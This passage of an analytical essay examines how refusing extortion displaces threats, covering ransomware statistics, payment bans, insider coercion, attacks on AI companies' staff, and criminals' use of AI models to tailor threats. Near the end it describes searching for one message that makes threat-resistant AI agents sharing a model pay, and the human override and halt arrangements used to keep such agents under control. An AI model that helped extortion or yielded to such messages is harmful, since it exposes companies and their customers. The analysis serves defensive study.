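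The median payment can rise even if no victim pays more. Suppose six small firms pay $10,000 each and four large ones pay $100,000 each, so the median is $10,000. If four of the small firms stop paying, the median rises to $100,000, while the total falls by 9%. The Record, a news site, attributes the rise in Chainalysis's median to gangs concentrating on larger victims, but the median would also rise if more small victims refused to pay.

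### Counting the victims

Many gangs run leak sites, where they name victims and publish stolen data. The number of victims listed rose 44% in 2025 according to TRM Labs, and 50% according to the figures Chainalysis uses. *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (Davison, 2026) reports that the security company Check Point counted record numbers again in the third quarter of 2026.

More listings don't necessarily mean more attacks. A speaker in SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less* noted that gangs may list more victims because more of them refuse to pay, which forces the gangs to carry out their threats. Suppose gangs list every victim who refuses and none who pays. By Chainalysis's payment rates, they would have listed 36% of their victims in 2024 and 71% in 2025. A 50% rise in listings would then mean that attacks had fallen by about a quarter.

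Leak-site counts are imperfect. Some victims pay after a gang has listed them, and the incident-response firm Arete told Chainalysis that several groups had reposted old victims or copied names from other groups' sites. FinCEN's data, which don't rely on leak sites, show that incidents fell by only 2% in 2024 while payments fell by a third. But the banks that report to FinCEN probably hear about an attack more often when the victim pays. We can't tell from these records whether refusing to pay has made attacks rarer or more common.

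Ransom payments are also a poor measure of harm. An attack on Jaguar Land Rover in 2025 stopped production in several countries and did an estimated $2.5 billion of damage, about three times the total ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. If gangs attack more organisations to collect the same amount of money, people are worse off.

### From locked files to stolen data

Backups don't stop an attacker from publishing copied files, and the CL0P gang has run five campaigns that rely on this. According to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), the gang buys knowledge of a secret flaw in widely used business software, copies data from as many of the software's users as it can before anyone notices, and demands money from each of them without encrypting anything.

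CL0P's first campaign, in early 2021, affected more than 100 organisations. Coveware estimates that about 25% of them paid, which probably brought in tens of millions of dollars. The flaw it exploited reportedly cost a few hundred thousand dollars. If a gang demanded $1 million from each of 100 victims, a single payment would cover that cost. A low chance that any one victim will pay therefore does little to discourage an attacker who can threaten a hundred targets through one break-in.

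Other gangs have followed. Muncaster (2026), in *Extortion-Only Attacks Increase, With Data Theft Dominating Ransomware*, reports a rise in attacks without encryption, and according to leaked chat logs, the Silent Ransom Group had largely stopped encrypting victims' files. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Ransomware Task Force* (2026) credits the success of the institute's own task force with helping to push criminals towards extortion without encryption. Better defences may well have encouraged the change, but they can't have started it, because the task force published its recommendations in April 2021, after CL0P's first campaign had begun.

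Victims have since learned that they get very little by paying for silence. Police who seized the LockBit gang's systems found that criminals often kept data after the victim had paid. The Silent Ransom Group's leaked chats included the names of several organisations that had paid to keep the attacks on them secret. Coveware now expects some gangs to return to simpler methods, and Sophos found that encryption was rising in 2026. Gangs seem to move back and forth between methods as victims learn to resist each one.

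The move to data theft also changes who suffers when a target refuses to pay. An organisation without backups that refuses to pay to unlock its files suffers much of the harm itself. When it refuses to pay for stolen data, more of the harm falls on the people described in the files. An attack on the dialysis company DaVita exposed the records of almost 2.7 million patients. Their position resembles that of the treasury agent's customers, who have the most to lose from a threat but no say in the response.

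### Employees, customers and smaller firms

Arete told Chainalysis that some gangs have responded to falling payments by contacting the employees and even the customers of the organisations they attack. Others study the stolen files to make more specific threats. The company is still the target if a gang asks customers to put pressure on it, but the customers become targets too if the gang demands money from them. Arete doesn't say how often either happens, so we can't use its account to estimate what share of extortion is displaced.

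Gangs may also be moving to smaller organisations. Corsin Camichel, who founded the leak-site tracker eCrime.ch, sees fewer attacks on large organisations and more on small and medium-sized ones, which attackers assume will pay faster. TRM Labs found that the number of ransomware variants receiving payments of $1,000 to $10,000 rose from six to 15. Sophos reports that organisations with 100 to 250 employees are falling further behind larger ones at stopping an attack before it encrypts their data.

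This looks like displacement onto weaker targets, but the evidence is thin. Camichel's view is an expert's impression, and TRM Labs counted variants, not victims. New gangs with little reputation may also have to accept small payments regardless of what large companies do. Some attackers still choose rich targets carefully. Coveware warns that gangs are using the profile pages on law firms' websites to pick out senior partners, then calling or emailing them with a story designed to gain access to their files.

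### Refusal, cheap entry and police action

Payment rates would have to fall much further to make ransomware unprofitable. Galinkin (2021), in *Winning the Ransomware Lottery*, put the cost of an attack at $4,200 and assumed that 54% of attacks encrypt the victim's data. With average payments between about $170,000 and $312,000, attackers would break even if only 2.5% to 4.6% of the victims of successful attacks paid. With Chainalysis's median payment for 2025, the break-even rate would be about 13%, less than half of the estimated payment rate. The true break-even rate is probably lower than 13%, because profits depend on the average payment, which a few very large ransoms raise above the median.

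Galinkin expected criminals to give up ransomware before profits reached zero. Cutting the payment rate from 56% to 28% would reduce the expected gain to between $21,600 and $43,000 per attack, which Galinkin compared with what a software engineer could earn in Europe. But an affiliate can attack many organisations in a year. Chainalysis estimated that the payment rate in 2025 was close to 28%, yet gangs claimed more victims than ever.

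Three changes overlap in these figures, and each could explain part of the pattern:

- **Refusal.** Payments per listed victim fell by about 39% in 2025, by Chainalysis's figures. Gangs that need a steady income may be attacking more organisations to make up the difference.
- **Cheaper entry.** The average price of access to a victim's network fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to the security firm Darkweb IQ. This could bring in new attackers even if victims paid as often as before.
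- **Police action.** FinCEN's fall in payments in 2024 followed American and British operations against two major groups. Police may therefore have caused some of the decline that looks like refusal. By exposing LockBit's broken promises, they also gave later victims a reason to refuse.

We could separate these causes by checking whether the extra attacks came from established gangs or from newcomers. TRM Labs identified 93 new variants in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and Check Point found that the ten largest groups accounted for less than half of activity in the third quarter of 2026. These findings suggest newcomers, but experienced criminals can also operate under new names. TRM Labs says that affiliates regroup within weeks when police break up their gang. Google Cloud reports that two established gangs, Qilin and Akira, filled the gap left by LockBit and other weakened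 groups. This is displacement by perpetrator, and it would have happened even if victims had kept paying as before.

### When backups protect a whole industry

*On the Economics of Ransomware* (Laszka, Farhang and Grossklags, 2017) models how backups could deter attackers as well as help victims recover. In the model, an organisation pays only if the ransom is no larger than *L* ÷ *b*, where *L* is the cost of permanently losing its data and *b* is its backup effort, roughly how often it makes copies. If losing a year's data would cost a company $1.2 million, monthly backups limit the loss to about $100,000, so it won't pay more than that. With weekly backups, the limit is about $23,000.

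The attacker chooses how much ransom to demand and how much effort to put into attacks. Its profit is the number of paying victims multiplied by the ransom, minus the cost of that effort and a fixed cost for developing the software. If enough organisations back up often enough, no ransom they would pay can cover those costs, and the attacker gives up.

Whether they reach that point depends on the price of backups. The paper simulates 100 similar organisations, each with a wealth of 100 units. When a unit of backup effort costs less than 0.5, organisations make enough copies out of self-interest to deter the attacker. Between 0.5 and 1, they cut back on backups and the attacker returns, although they would all be better off if they kept up the effort.

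In the model, organisations can gain a lot by coordinating. Suppose a unit of effort costs 0.75. Organisations that prepare only for accidental data loss each expect to lose about 3.3 units to attacks. If they all increased their effort by 18%, attacks would stop being profitable, at a net cost of only about 0.05 units each. But once the attacks stopped, each organisation could save a little by cutting back, and if enough did, the attacker would return. An industry therefore needs a rule, an insurer or some other way to keep everyone's effort up.

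The model also produces displacement between two groups of targets, such as hospitals and universities. If data loss becomes more costly for hospitals, they will pay higher ransoms, so the attacker concentrates on them and universities become safer. By the same logic, better backups in hospitals could send attackers to universities. Laszka and colleagues call this a substitution effect. They expect it to be strong when attackers choose specific targets, for example by writing deceptive emails to particular people, and to matter less when they attack whoever has a weakness.

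The model has a single attacker, so it leaves out newcomers and competition between gangs. It also covers only encrypted files. Laszka and colleagues point out that backups don't deter data theft as they do encryption, so the gangs' shift to stealing data has weakened backups, the defence with the best claim to protect everyone.

### Banning payment

A government can also forbid victims from paying, which makes refusal a legal commitment instead of a choice under pressure. North Carolina banned payments by state agencies and local governments in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022, but neither ban covers private companies.

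These laws are difficult to evaluate. Suppose a state's public bodies normally suffer 20 attacks a year. Chance alone could easily produce 12 or 28, so a ban would have to prevent nearly half the attacks for its effect to stand out in a single year's count. An evaluator would also have to look for displaced attacks among thousands of private companies in every state. Without a study that solves these problems, the two bans can't show whether partial coverage diverts attacks.

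Britain is planning a broader ban. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would bar public bodies, including hospitals, schools and councils, and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, from paying ransoms. The ban is not yet law, but the government intends to include it in the National Security Bill. It will also cover extortion based only on stolen data, and organisations that break it could face fines, according to Zorz (2026), *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs*.

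Other private companies will remain free to pay. The government had earlier proposed that they notify officials before paying, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions. Martin (2026), in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements*, found no mention of that proposal in the announcement. Medium and large organisations will have to report attacks within 72 hours, but need to disclose a payment only after making it.

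A partial ban could turn gangs from hospitals to private companies that can still legally pay, though the usual reply is that most gangs don't choose victims so carefully. In early 2025 the defence think tank RUSI held a workshop with 38 participants, mostly senior people from industry. Some doubted that a ban would greatly reduce attacks, because attackers are opportunistic and Britain probably accounts for a single-digit percentage of victims worldwide. Suppose 5% of a gang's victims are British and the ban covers a fifth of those. If all the covered victims stopped paying, the gang's overall payment rate would fall from 28% to about 27.7%, a change it would hardly notice.

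However, this reply also undermines the case for the ban. The government expects the ban to make critical services less attractive to criminals, but it will not divert or deter gangs that ignore who can pay. Even so, a gang that breaks into networks at random may then discover that one belongs to a council and another to a law firm. If it has time to pursue only one, the ban gives it a reason to choose the law firm.

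Attackers will easily recognise a school or a council, but not always a critical infrastructure operator. The government will tell these operators that the ban covers them but, for security reasons, won't publish a full list. A spokesperson did not respond when Martin asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay. Secrecy could also make companies that resemble infrastructure operators less attractive targets, but only if failed attacks cost gangs a lot or victims covered by the ban are common. Neither seems likely when access to a network sells for a few hundred dollars.

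The reporting duty could eventually help settle the question, because it applies to many companies that the ban leaves out. Officials could check whether attacks on those companies rise as attacks on hospitals and councils fall. But if the ban and the duty start together, companies will report attacks they would have kept quiet before, and the increase in reports could look like displacement. Collecting reports for a year before the ban takes effect would give officials a baseline. However, small businesses, which may be the easiest to extort, would still report only if they chose to.

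## Coercing people when systems are hard to coerce

A ban on ransom payments leaves gangs free to threaten whoever can still pay, and inside a company that may be one person. If the treasury agent never gives in but the finance director can overrule it, an extortionist has an obvious reason to threaten the director. Criminals have similarly targeted people at a port, in banks and among cryptocurrency owners because those people could open something the criminals couldn't, though it is less clear that better security led them to do so.

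### Rotterdam: more bribery than threats

Traffickers bring cocaine into Rotterdam, Europe's largest port, in containers of legal goods, and have to get it out without customs noticing. *Getting a foot in the door* (Roks, Bisschop and Staring, 2020) describes how port companies responded to break-ins with better fences, cameras, guards and access cards. Some traffickers apparently moved to depots for empty containers, which had little security. They also looked for employees who could lend a card, locate a container or keep one away from inspectors. Roks and colleagues interviewed more than 70 people and studied ten police investigations, all of which contained signs of inside help. The only case of displacement by perpetrator in CREST's review comes from this study.

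Most of the insiders whose motives are known helped for money. One network paid about €8,000 for an access card. Only one suspect in the ten investigations said he had been forced to help. He said he was threatened at gunpoint, but he also had a reason to say so. Kassa and Costa (2025) point out in *Corruption as a facilitator of drug trafficking in the port of Rotterdam* that officials who colluded willingly can plausibly claim coercion afterwards.

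Criminals sometimes combine bribes with threats. Kassa and Costa quote the head of the port's police, who describes criminals offering an employee money two or three times and then, in some cases, saying, "We know where your kids are going to school." They also cite work by Europol, the EU's police agency, which describes threats as a way to keep a bribed official cooperating. Europol has also documented a third method, in which criminal groups send associates into police or customs training to get jobs there.

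Rotterdam is therefore better evidence that criminals will look for insiders than that they will threaten them. A trafficker with plenty of cash will usually try bribery first, because a bribed employee has a reason to keep quiet, while a threatened one has a reason to call the police. An extortionist who wants $2 million from the treasury agent's company could likewise offer the finance director a share.

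It is unclear whether tighter security caused the change. According to Roks and colleagues, research on 15 Dutch cases from the late 1990s and early 2000s found that traffickers didn't need corrupt customs officers because they so rarely got caught. A later analysis of 16 cases found that traffickers often used corruption. Between 1994 and 2019, the share of cargo that the authorities checked rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. But the trade seems to have grown as well. Seizures at the port almost doubled in 2019 alone, to nearly 34 tonnes, and a bigger trade needs more helpers regardless of security. Roks and colleagues also chose their ten cases on the advice of police and prosecutors, to cover a range of smuggling methods, so "ten out of ten" can't be treated as a rate for smuggling cases in general.

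Kassa and Costa cite only one direct test, from 2019, and it did not robustly confirm that more effective enforcement makes officials more susceptible to corruption. One law enforcement official told them that corruption hadn't increased, but had changed form and become easier to see. Insiders in the police files mostly helped traffickers get round particular controls, such as a locked gate or a planned inspection. Security therefore probably determined what traffickers wanted insiders for, even if it didn't determine how many they recruited.

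### Tiger kidnapping

In a "tiger kidnapping", criminals take a hostage and force somebody close to the hostage to steal for them. The name refers to how they stalk the family beforehand. *Why crime occurs where it does* (Synnott, 2013) describes the 2009 robbery of the Bank of Ireland in Dublin. Six masked men held a bank employee overnight with his partner and two relatives, one of them a child of five. In the morning they drove his family to another county and sent him to work with a photograph of them being held at gunpoint. He showed it to his colleagues, who helped him take more than €7 million. The police learned of the crime only after he had handed over the money.

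The link between coercion and hard-to-open safes is closer in these robberies than at Rotterdam. IFSEC Insider's *Eye of the tiger* (2008), an article for security professionals, explains that gangs look for a "human key" instead of planning how to defeat alarms and locks. In some cases they forced an employee to describe the security and then went in without them. Most of those attempts failed because the robbers couldn't turn off the alarm or open the safe without the employee's help on the spot.

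Kidnapping in Northern Ireland has a competing explanation. *Major Cash Robberies*, a police presentation (Skelton, 2005), attributes the region's organised crime partly to groups with "skills honed in terrorism". Men who already knew how to hold hostages might have turned to kidnapping even if safes had been easy to open. Recorded robberies there fell from about 2,500 to 1,500 in two years. We would expect this if robbers were switching to kidnapping, but also if there were fewer robbers.

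The counts don't settle this. Britain had seven reported cases in 2001 and 20 in 2006. In Ireland, an official answer published by the Oireachtas (2013), the Irish parliament, shows a rise from one case in 2005 to eight in 2010. It lists 11 cases for 2006 to 2008, but an earlier answer, in Oireachtas (2010), lists six for the same years. The higher figure is surprising because it covers only companies that had signed up to the official kidnapping protocols. Synnott found that the police had no separate category for the crime, and he had to discard eight of the 23 cases they gave him. Some of the rise may therefore be due to better recording.

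The later fall is harder to attribute to chance. Irish cases dropped from seven in 2011 to one in 2012. If the rate had stayed at seven a year, the average for 2009 to 2011, the chance of so few cases in a year would have been less than 1%. In late 2009 the justice minister told the Oireachtas (2009) that new measures would include limiting access to cash. This may have worked, but cases rose in 2010, so either it worked slowly or something else also contributed, perhaps the arrest of one or two gangs.

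There are also signs of displacement between employers. IFSEC Insider reports that gangs had begun to target fast-food chains and busy shops, where physical security seemed weaker than in banks. The article suggests that less skilled criminals may have been copying the method, so the bank robbers hadn't necessarily switched targets.

### Physical attacks on cryptocurrency holders

In a well-known web comic, two people plan to get into an encrypted laptop by hitting its owner with a $5 wrench until he gives up the password, rather than by breaking the encryption. Cryptocurrency holders now call this a wrench attack. In *Investigating Wrench Attacks*, Ordekian, Atondo-Siu and colleagues (2024) found 105 of them in news reports from around the world, including 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings and six murders. Most of the attacks succeeded.

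This looks like the clearest case of a system's protection putting a person at risk. Somebody who keeps their own digital keys can transfer a fortune alone, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Ordekian and colleagues found that users with advanced security experience were not immune. CryptoUK's *The Rise of Crypto Wrench Attacks* (2025), which summarises advice from London's Metropolitan Police, warns that strong cryptography can't protect a holder against physical force.

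But thieves could still steal cryptocurrency digitally, and reportedly took $3.8 billion of it in 2022. Physical attacks also go back to Bitcoin's early days. Bentham's Gaze's *$5 Wrench Attacks* (2025), a follow-up to the study, reports that a quarter of the attacks in the study happened around in-person trades. Someone who meets a stranger to trade valuable property can be robbed whether or not the property is well encrypted.

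The follow-up also reports that attacks have increased rapidly worldwide since the study appeared. Again, a simpler explanation than better security is that holders became much richer targets, because the price of a bitcoin rose more than sixfold between the end of 2022 and July 2025. Press interest has probably grown too, though many victims still keep quiet for fear of another attack. All the victims Ordekian and colleagues interviewed had volunteered as experts and revealed only during the conversation that they had been attacked. A fair test of the hardening explanation would compare people who hold their own keys with equally wealthy people who keep their money with an exchange that can block suspicious transfers.

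### One threat, several arrangements

In all three precedents, security better explains why criminals targeted a particular person than how much crime there was. The finance director can therefore be worse off even if the number of extortionists stays the same.

In the treasury case, much depends on who can release the money. The extortionist demands $2 million and would spend $50,000 attacking the customers if refused. Stealing the addresses and making contact would cost another $50,000. By the earlier formula, the threat is worth making if the probability of compliance is above 100,000 ÷ 2,050,000, or about 4.9%.

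If the agent decides alone and never pays, the extortionist expects to lose $100,000. Now let the director overrule it. The company's compliance probability becomes

*a* + (1 − *a*)*qh*

where *a* is the agent's own compliance probability, *q* is the chance that a refused demand reaches a human who can concede, and *h* is the chance that this human does. For an agent that never pays, *a* is 0 and only *qh* remains. The extortionist can push *q* close to 1 by telephoning the director. After that, the director's compliance probability is the company's, however firm the agent is.

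Requiring several people to agree helps, but less than it seems to. Suppose each manager would give in half the time.

| Who can release the money | Compliance probability | Extortionist's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | 0 | −$100,000 |
| One director | 0.5 | $925,000 |
| Any one of three managers | 0.875 | About $1.69 million |
| Three managers together, deciding independently | 0.125 | About $156,000 |
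| Three managers together, influencing one another | 0.405 | About $730,000 |

The last row assumes that once the first manager gives in, each of the others agrees 90% of the time. This is closer to what happened in Dublin, where one frightened man with a photograph persuaded his colleagues. The treasury managers would also be worrying about the same customers, so whatever persuades one would probably persuade the rest. Even if they decided independently, it would take five of them to bring the probability below 4.9%, unless threatening each extra manager added to the extortionist's costs.

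The third row describes many real companies. Giving several managers the power to overrule the agent is convenient when one of them is on holiday, but it lets an extortionist threaten each in turn.

### Threats against AI company staff

An extortionist may want the AI system itself. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its developer's permission. The RAND Corporation's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) lists bribery and extortion of staff among 38 ways to attack a developer, and recommends giving fewer people access to the weights.

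Threat-resistant AI would do little to cause this kind of extortion. A model doesn't normally have the authority to hand over its own weights, so making it refuse threats wouldn't take away a method thieves were using. Better computer security might lead thieves to coerce staff instead, as better safes may have led bank robbers to do.

Threats to make an employee alter a system are more closely connected. If an agent refuses every threat, an extortionist could force an engineer at its developer to add an exception for certain messages. That change might expose every company that uses the agent to extortion again. If it made 20 companies pay $2 million each, for a total of $40 million, and costs were the same as before, the threat would be worth making even if the engineer had only a 0.25% chance of complying. The developer can undo such a change once somebody notices it, but nobody can recall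 stolen weights. Reviews and waiting periods therefore protect better against sabotage than against the theft of weights.

The people at risk may be fairly junior. IFSEC Insider found that tiger kidnappers were more interested in supervisors and counter staff, who handled money every day, than in senior managers. At an AI company, the equivalent might be an engineer who maintains the servers. Finding one may not be hard, since many AI researchers and engineers publish under their own names. In Rotterdam, a customs official gave a criminal group the names and contact details of colleagues who worked on container scanning. The port now advises officials not to post photographs of their work on social media.

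A developer can also reduce the number of people worth threatening. An interviewee in Roks and colleagues' study asked why a crane operator or doorman should know where a particular container is. Similarly, an engineer who repairs servers may not need a way to copy the data on them. But the risk may then shift to other employees. Kassa and Costa warn of this in Dutch customs, where the authorities reduced the discretion of officers in high-risk posts, which made them less useful to traffickers.

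### Shared authority, limits and delays

The obvious remedy is to split authority between people whom an extortionist can't easily coerce together. Requiring two people in the same branch to open the safe is weak protection, because tiger kidnappers pick an employee who can win over a colleague. IFSEC Insider recommends putting the second person at another location and giving staff an agreed way to signal that they are acting under duress. Distance makes coercion harder, but not impossible. In the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Belfast, the gang threatened the families of two bank officials at once and took more than £22 million (Associated Press, *$42 Million Bank Robbery in Northern Ireland*). A company that splits authority should therefore also hide who holds it, or it may put more families in danger.

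A limit on what one person can release may do more. If the director could override the agent to release at most $50,000, the extortionist in the example would only break even, even if the director were certain to pay. The limit has to cover a month or a year, since an extortionist could otherwise demand $50,000 every day. The limit would also slow a real emergency payment of $60,000.

Delays are less certain to help. A gang that has to guard hostages for two more days spends more and is more likely to get caught, but the hostages are also held for longer. An extortionist threatening the treasury agent's customers, who are still at home, loses little by waiting, though the police have more time to warn them. A short delay may achieve nothing. The Dublin gang held its hostages overnight anyway, so a time lock that opened each morning would not have hindered it.

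Some employees would rather have no authority at all. The Irish Examiner's *Tiger kidnappings* (2003) reports that the Irish bank officials' union threatened to instruct its members to stop acting as key holders unless security improved. A person who can truthfully say "I can't" is in the same position as Schelling's truck driver, whose sign told robbers that he didn't control the lock.

The robbers have to know this in advance and believe it. Ordekian and colleagues include the possibility that the victim owns no cryptocurrency among the ways a wrench attack can fail, but an attack that fails this way can still hurt the victim. Victims sometimes hand over false passwords or keys, so an attacker may not believe one who really has nothing more to give. A company that takes away its director's power to pay should publish the rule, let an outsider check it, and make sure the director can't get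 round it by persuading someone else.

All these measures burden the people who are in danger when they first take effect. The Irish justice minister argued that the country would stop tiger kidnappings only by making them unsuccessful, and that this would protect bank employees in future. That may well be true, but an employee whose family is being held hostage now does not benefit from the later kidnappings that his refusal prevents.

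### Keeping the power to correct the agent

The director who can be forced to pay is also the person who can correct the agent when it is wrong. An agent that refuses threats will sometimes mistake an honest supplier's warning for extortion. If it handles 20,000 invoices a year and makes this mistake once in every 1,000, the director has to override it 20 times. If the director also gives in to one real threat a year, 20 of the 21 overrides are corrections the company wants. Removing the director's power to override the agent would prevent the one extorted payment but also block the 20 legitimate ones.

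A company can avoid part of this conflict by separating the power to stop the agent from the power to make it pay. Any manager could immediately halt the agent or block a payment, but several people in different places would have to approve a payment the agent had refused. An extortionist who wants $2 million gains nothing by forcing a manager to block payments, which would only delay the money owed to suppliers.

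The separation works less well when stopping the system is harmful. A rival could threaten a manager into halting the agent on payday. If the agent ordered medicines for a hospital, a halt could injure patients, so extortionists would have a reason to target whoever can halt it. The company would then need a fallback, such as a simpler program that continues routine orders, to reduce the damage from a halt.

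The same problem is more serious when changing the refusal policy. Suppose the agent starts treating a regulator's lawful demands as threats. If nobody can rewrite the policy, an extortionist has no reason to threaten the developer's engineers, but nobody can fix the mistake either. If one engineer can rewrite it within minutes, an extortionist would target that engineer. A compromise is to let people stop the agent immediately but require two weeks and several independent reviews before a new policy takes effect. The company would have to manage without the agent for those two weeks, and would face pressure to allow faster changes after the first expensive mistake.

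## How AI changes the cost of extortion and the supply of targets

Tiger kidnappers, who take hostages to force someone else to commit a crime, have to stalk a family before they can threaten anyone, whereas an AI system can read files an extortionist has stolen, pick a victim and write the threat within hours. AI also changes the supply of targets, because thousands of companies may run agents that use the same model and respond to threats in the same way.

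### Tailored threats at low cost

Herley's distinction between bulk attacks and attacks that need separate work on each victim depends on the cost of human attention. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models remove much of this cost. They use a simple formula:

value of an attack = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of preparing the attack

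Researching each victim was expensive, so criminals who attacked many people at once made a demand that would work on almost anyone, such as payment for unlocking encrypted files. A language model can search each victim's files for whatever that person would pay most to protect. Criminals could then extort someone who has good backups by threatening to reveal a secret found in the files.

Carlini's group used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to analyze half a million old emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. They gave the model each employee's emails and asked it to describe everyone that person wrote to. It correctly identified a man who was having an affair with a colleague, though it hadn't been told to look for affairs. Processing all the emails this way would cost several thousand dollars, or a few tens of dollars per employee.

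Suppose an extortionist spends $3,000 on an AI model to search for people with secrets, and finds one who would pay $5,000 with probability 0.3. The extortionist would collect $1,500 on average, half of what the search cost. If the model became ten times cheaper, the same search would cost $300 and earn an average profit of $1,200. By 2025, one small OpenAI model was already over 100 times cheaper than the original GPT-4 had been at launch, and better at finding passwords in the Enron emails. Unreliable models can still be profitable, because if a tenth of the attempts fail, the extortionist loses only about a tenth of the income.

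Writing in a language other than English also protects people less than it used to. Conventional software found less than a tenth as many passwords in Arabic, Bengali and Mandarin translations of the emails as in the English originals. The language model did about equally well in all ten languages tested.

Criminals were using AI this way within months. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an operation that used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations in about a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude analysed the victims' finances to set the ransom demands, which ranged from $75,000 to $500,000.

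Claude also wrote "profit plans" that listed several ways to make money from each victim. In an example that Anthropic reconstructed, the options were to demand money from an organisation, sell its data, or threaten its major donors individually with disclosure of their donations. The extortionist therefore had a list of other targets before anyone had refused to pay.

Whether a refusal displaces the threat depends on the order of these steps. The example recommends starting with the organisation. If the extortionist threatens the donors only after the organisation refuses, the refusal has displaced the threat onto them. But one of the listed options is to threaten both at the same time, and then the donors are in danger whatever the organisation does.

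Later cases involved more victims at once. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and demands money not to publish it. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customer organisations, using AI agents for nearly all the work. When such groups breach a supplier, they often threaten to publish its customers' data as well as its own, so most of the people who could be harmed do not decide whether to pay.

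*3AM Hits European Schools*, by Baciu, describes a ransomware affiliate who broke into a group of British schools in 2026. The affiliate took minutes to start each new task but only 40 to 101 seconds to retry a failed one, however much had to change between attempts. Baciu infers that a person was probably choosing the tasks while a language model handled the retries. Nothing in the case suggests that the affiliate turned to schools because other victims refused to pay.

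It is harder to say how much extortion AI has added. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) put the cost of one complete run of a laboratory prototype at about $0.70. That low cost makes small victims worth attacking, but it leaves out the costs of getting into a network and collecting the money. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56% between the first and second halves of the year they studied, though better detection may explain part of the rise.

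Victims report even wider use. In a survey by the security company Semperis, 84% said their attackers had used AI, according to CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. But victims often have little way of knowing. Even after a detailed investigation, Baciu's team could not tell which model the schools' attacker had used, or whether a person had been copying the model's answers by hand.

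*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) combined estimates from human and simulated experts in nine models of cyberattacks. In seven of the nine, the AI systems of the time increased the expected harm. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, higher success rates and more damage per attack, and no single factor dominated. The researchers advise against relying on the exact numbers.

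### Targets who were at risk anyway

When threats are easier to make, more people are in danger, but less of that danger comes from protecting somebody else. This is because protecting one target shifts threats to another only when there is a limit to how many threats an extortionist can make.

Suppose a region has 200 companies with ordinary AI agents and 800 small firms that are less profitable to threaten but still worth the effort. One extortionist works by hand and can make ten threats a month, while another uses AI and can make 1,000. All 200 companies then make their agents threat-resistant.

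| Extortionist | Threats against companies before | Threats against small firms before | Threats against small firms after | Displaced share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Uses AI | 200 | 800 | 800 | 0 |

The small firms are far worse off with the second extortionist, who threatens every one of them each month, but none of those threats happens because the companies are protected.

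If companies adopt threat-resistant agents in the same year that extortionists adopt AI, threats against companies will fall while threats against small firms rise from zero to 800. Cheaper threats cause all of that increase, but an evaluator could easily mistake it for displacement.

The second row assumes that AI does all the work, from finding a victim to collecting the money, but AI can't carry out a threat to attack the treasury agent's customers at home. If AI cuts the cost of preparing that threat from $50,000 to $1,000, the break-even compliance probability in the earlier example falls from about 4.9% to about 2.5%. The extortionist still needs people willing to commit violence, and if they are scarce, one company's refusal frees them to threaten another company's customers.

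Publishing stolen records costs almost nothing. An extortionist who spends $1,000 preparing a threat and demands $200,000 to keep customers' records private breaks even if the chance of payment is 0.5%. AI therefore gives extortionists a reason to prefer threats that a computer can carry out. It should reduce the displaced share most for those threats, provided that extortionists can also find enough accomplices to launder the payments.

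A large number of threats could also make each one less effective. People who receive threats every week may learn to ignore them, as most people ignore fraudulent emails. Threats that quoted their medical records would be harder to ignore.

### One model in many companies

Immobilisers took over a decade to reach most Dutch vehicles because owners had to replace their cars first. An AI developer can change how a model responds to threats with a single update. If one developer supplies the model behind 40% of treasury agents, that update could push the share of resistant agents past one-third, the point in the earlier example at which threatening agents at random stopped being profitable. Companies using the other 60% of agents would also be safer, but only if extortionists couldn't tell which agents were resistant.

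A large developer also has a better reason than a single company to care about displacement. A company benefits when an extortionist moves on to its competitor, but a developer that supplies both has only moved the problem from one customer to another. If displaced threats landed on companies at random, a developer with 40% of the market could expect about 40% of them to hit its own customers. It has no such commercial reason to worry about threats that shift from companies to individuals, such as a finance director's family.

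Shared models have a serious drawback, because a message that persuades one agent to pay may persuade them all. Suppose an extortionist could spend $100,000 looking for such a message, with a 1% chance of finding one, and each company would lose $50,000. Against one company, the search would be expected to bring in only $500, far less than it cost. Against 1,000 companies with the same model, it would be expected to bring in $500,000. The developer could fix the flaw with another update, but perhaps not before many of its customers had paid.

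Criminals already reuse successful attacks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking extortionist who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, repeating one method with small changes for each target. The method exploited weaknesses in the companies' software rather than a flaw in a model's resistance to threats, so the case is only an analogy.

An update may also fail to change how agents behave for some of the developer's own customers. A company might have told its agent to settle any demand below $5,000, because dealing with a threat costs more than that in staff time. Unless the developer forbids such instructions, the agent will keep paying after the update.

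### What an update would leave unprotected

Some of the agents left unprotected will use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. The best of these are only months behind the leading closed models in general ability, so companies may give up little by choosing one, but that gap doesn't measure resistance to threats. A developer could train an open-weight model to refuse to give in to threats, but couldn't force anyone to install the new version. A company that retrained its copy to handle invoices might also weaken that refusal without noticing.

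Extortionists can use open-weight models too, so if one model refuses to help them, they may just switch to another. *Ransomware 3.0* tested two such models from OpenAI. The larger one often refused to open sensitive files and completed that step in only 10% to 40% of runs, depending on the type of computer. The smaller one completed it in 90% to 100% of runs.

The same thing may be happening among closed models. Anthropic found malicious cyber activity on other Claude models but none on Claude Fable or Mythos, its most capable model classes, which have extra safeguards. The safeguards may have deterred criminals, or criminals may have chosen models that were easier to misuse.

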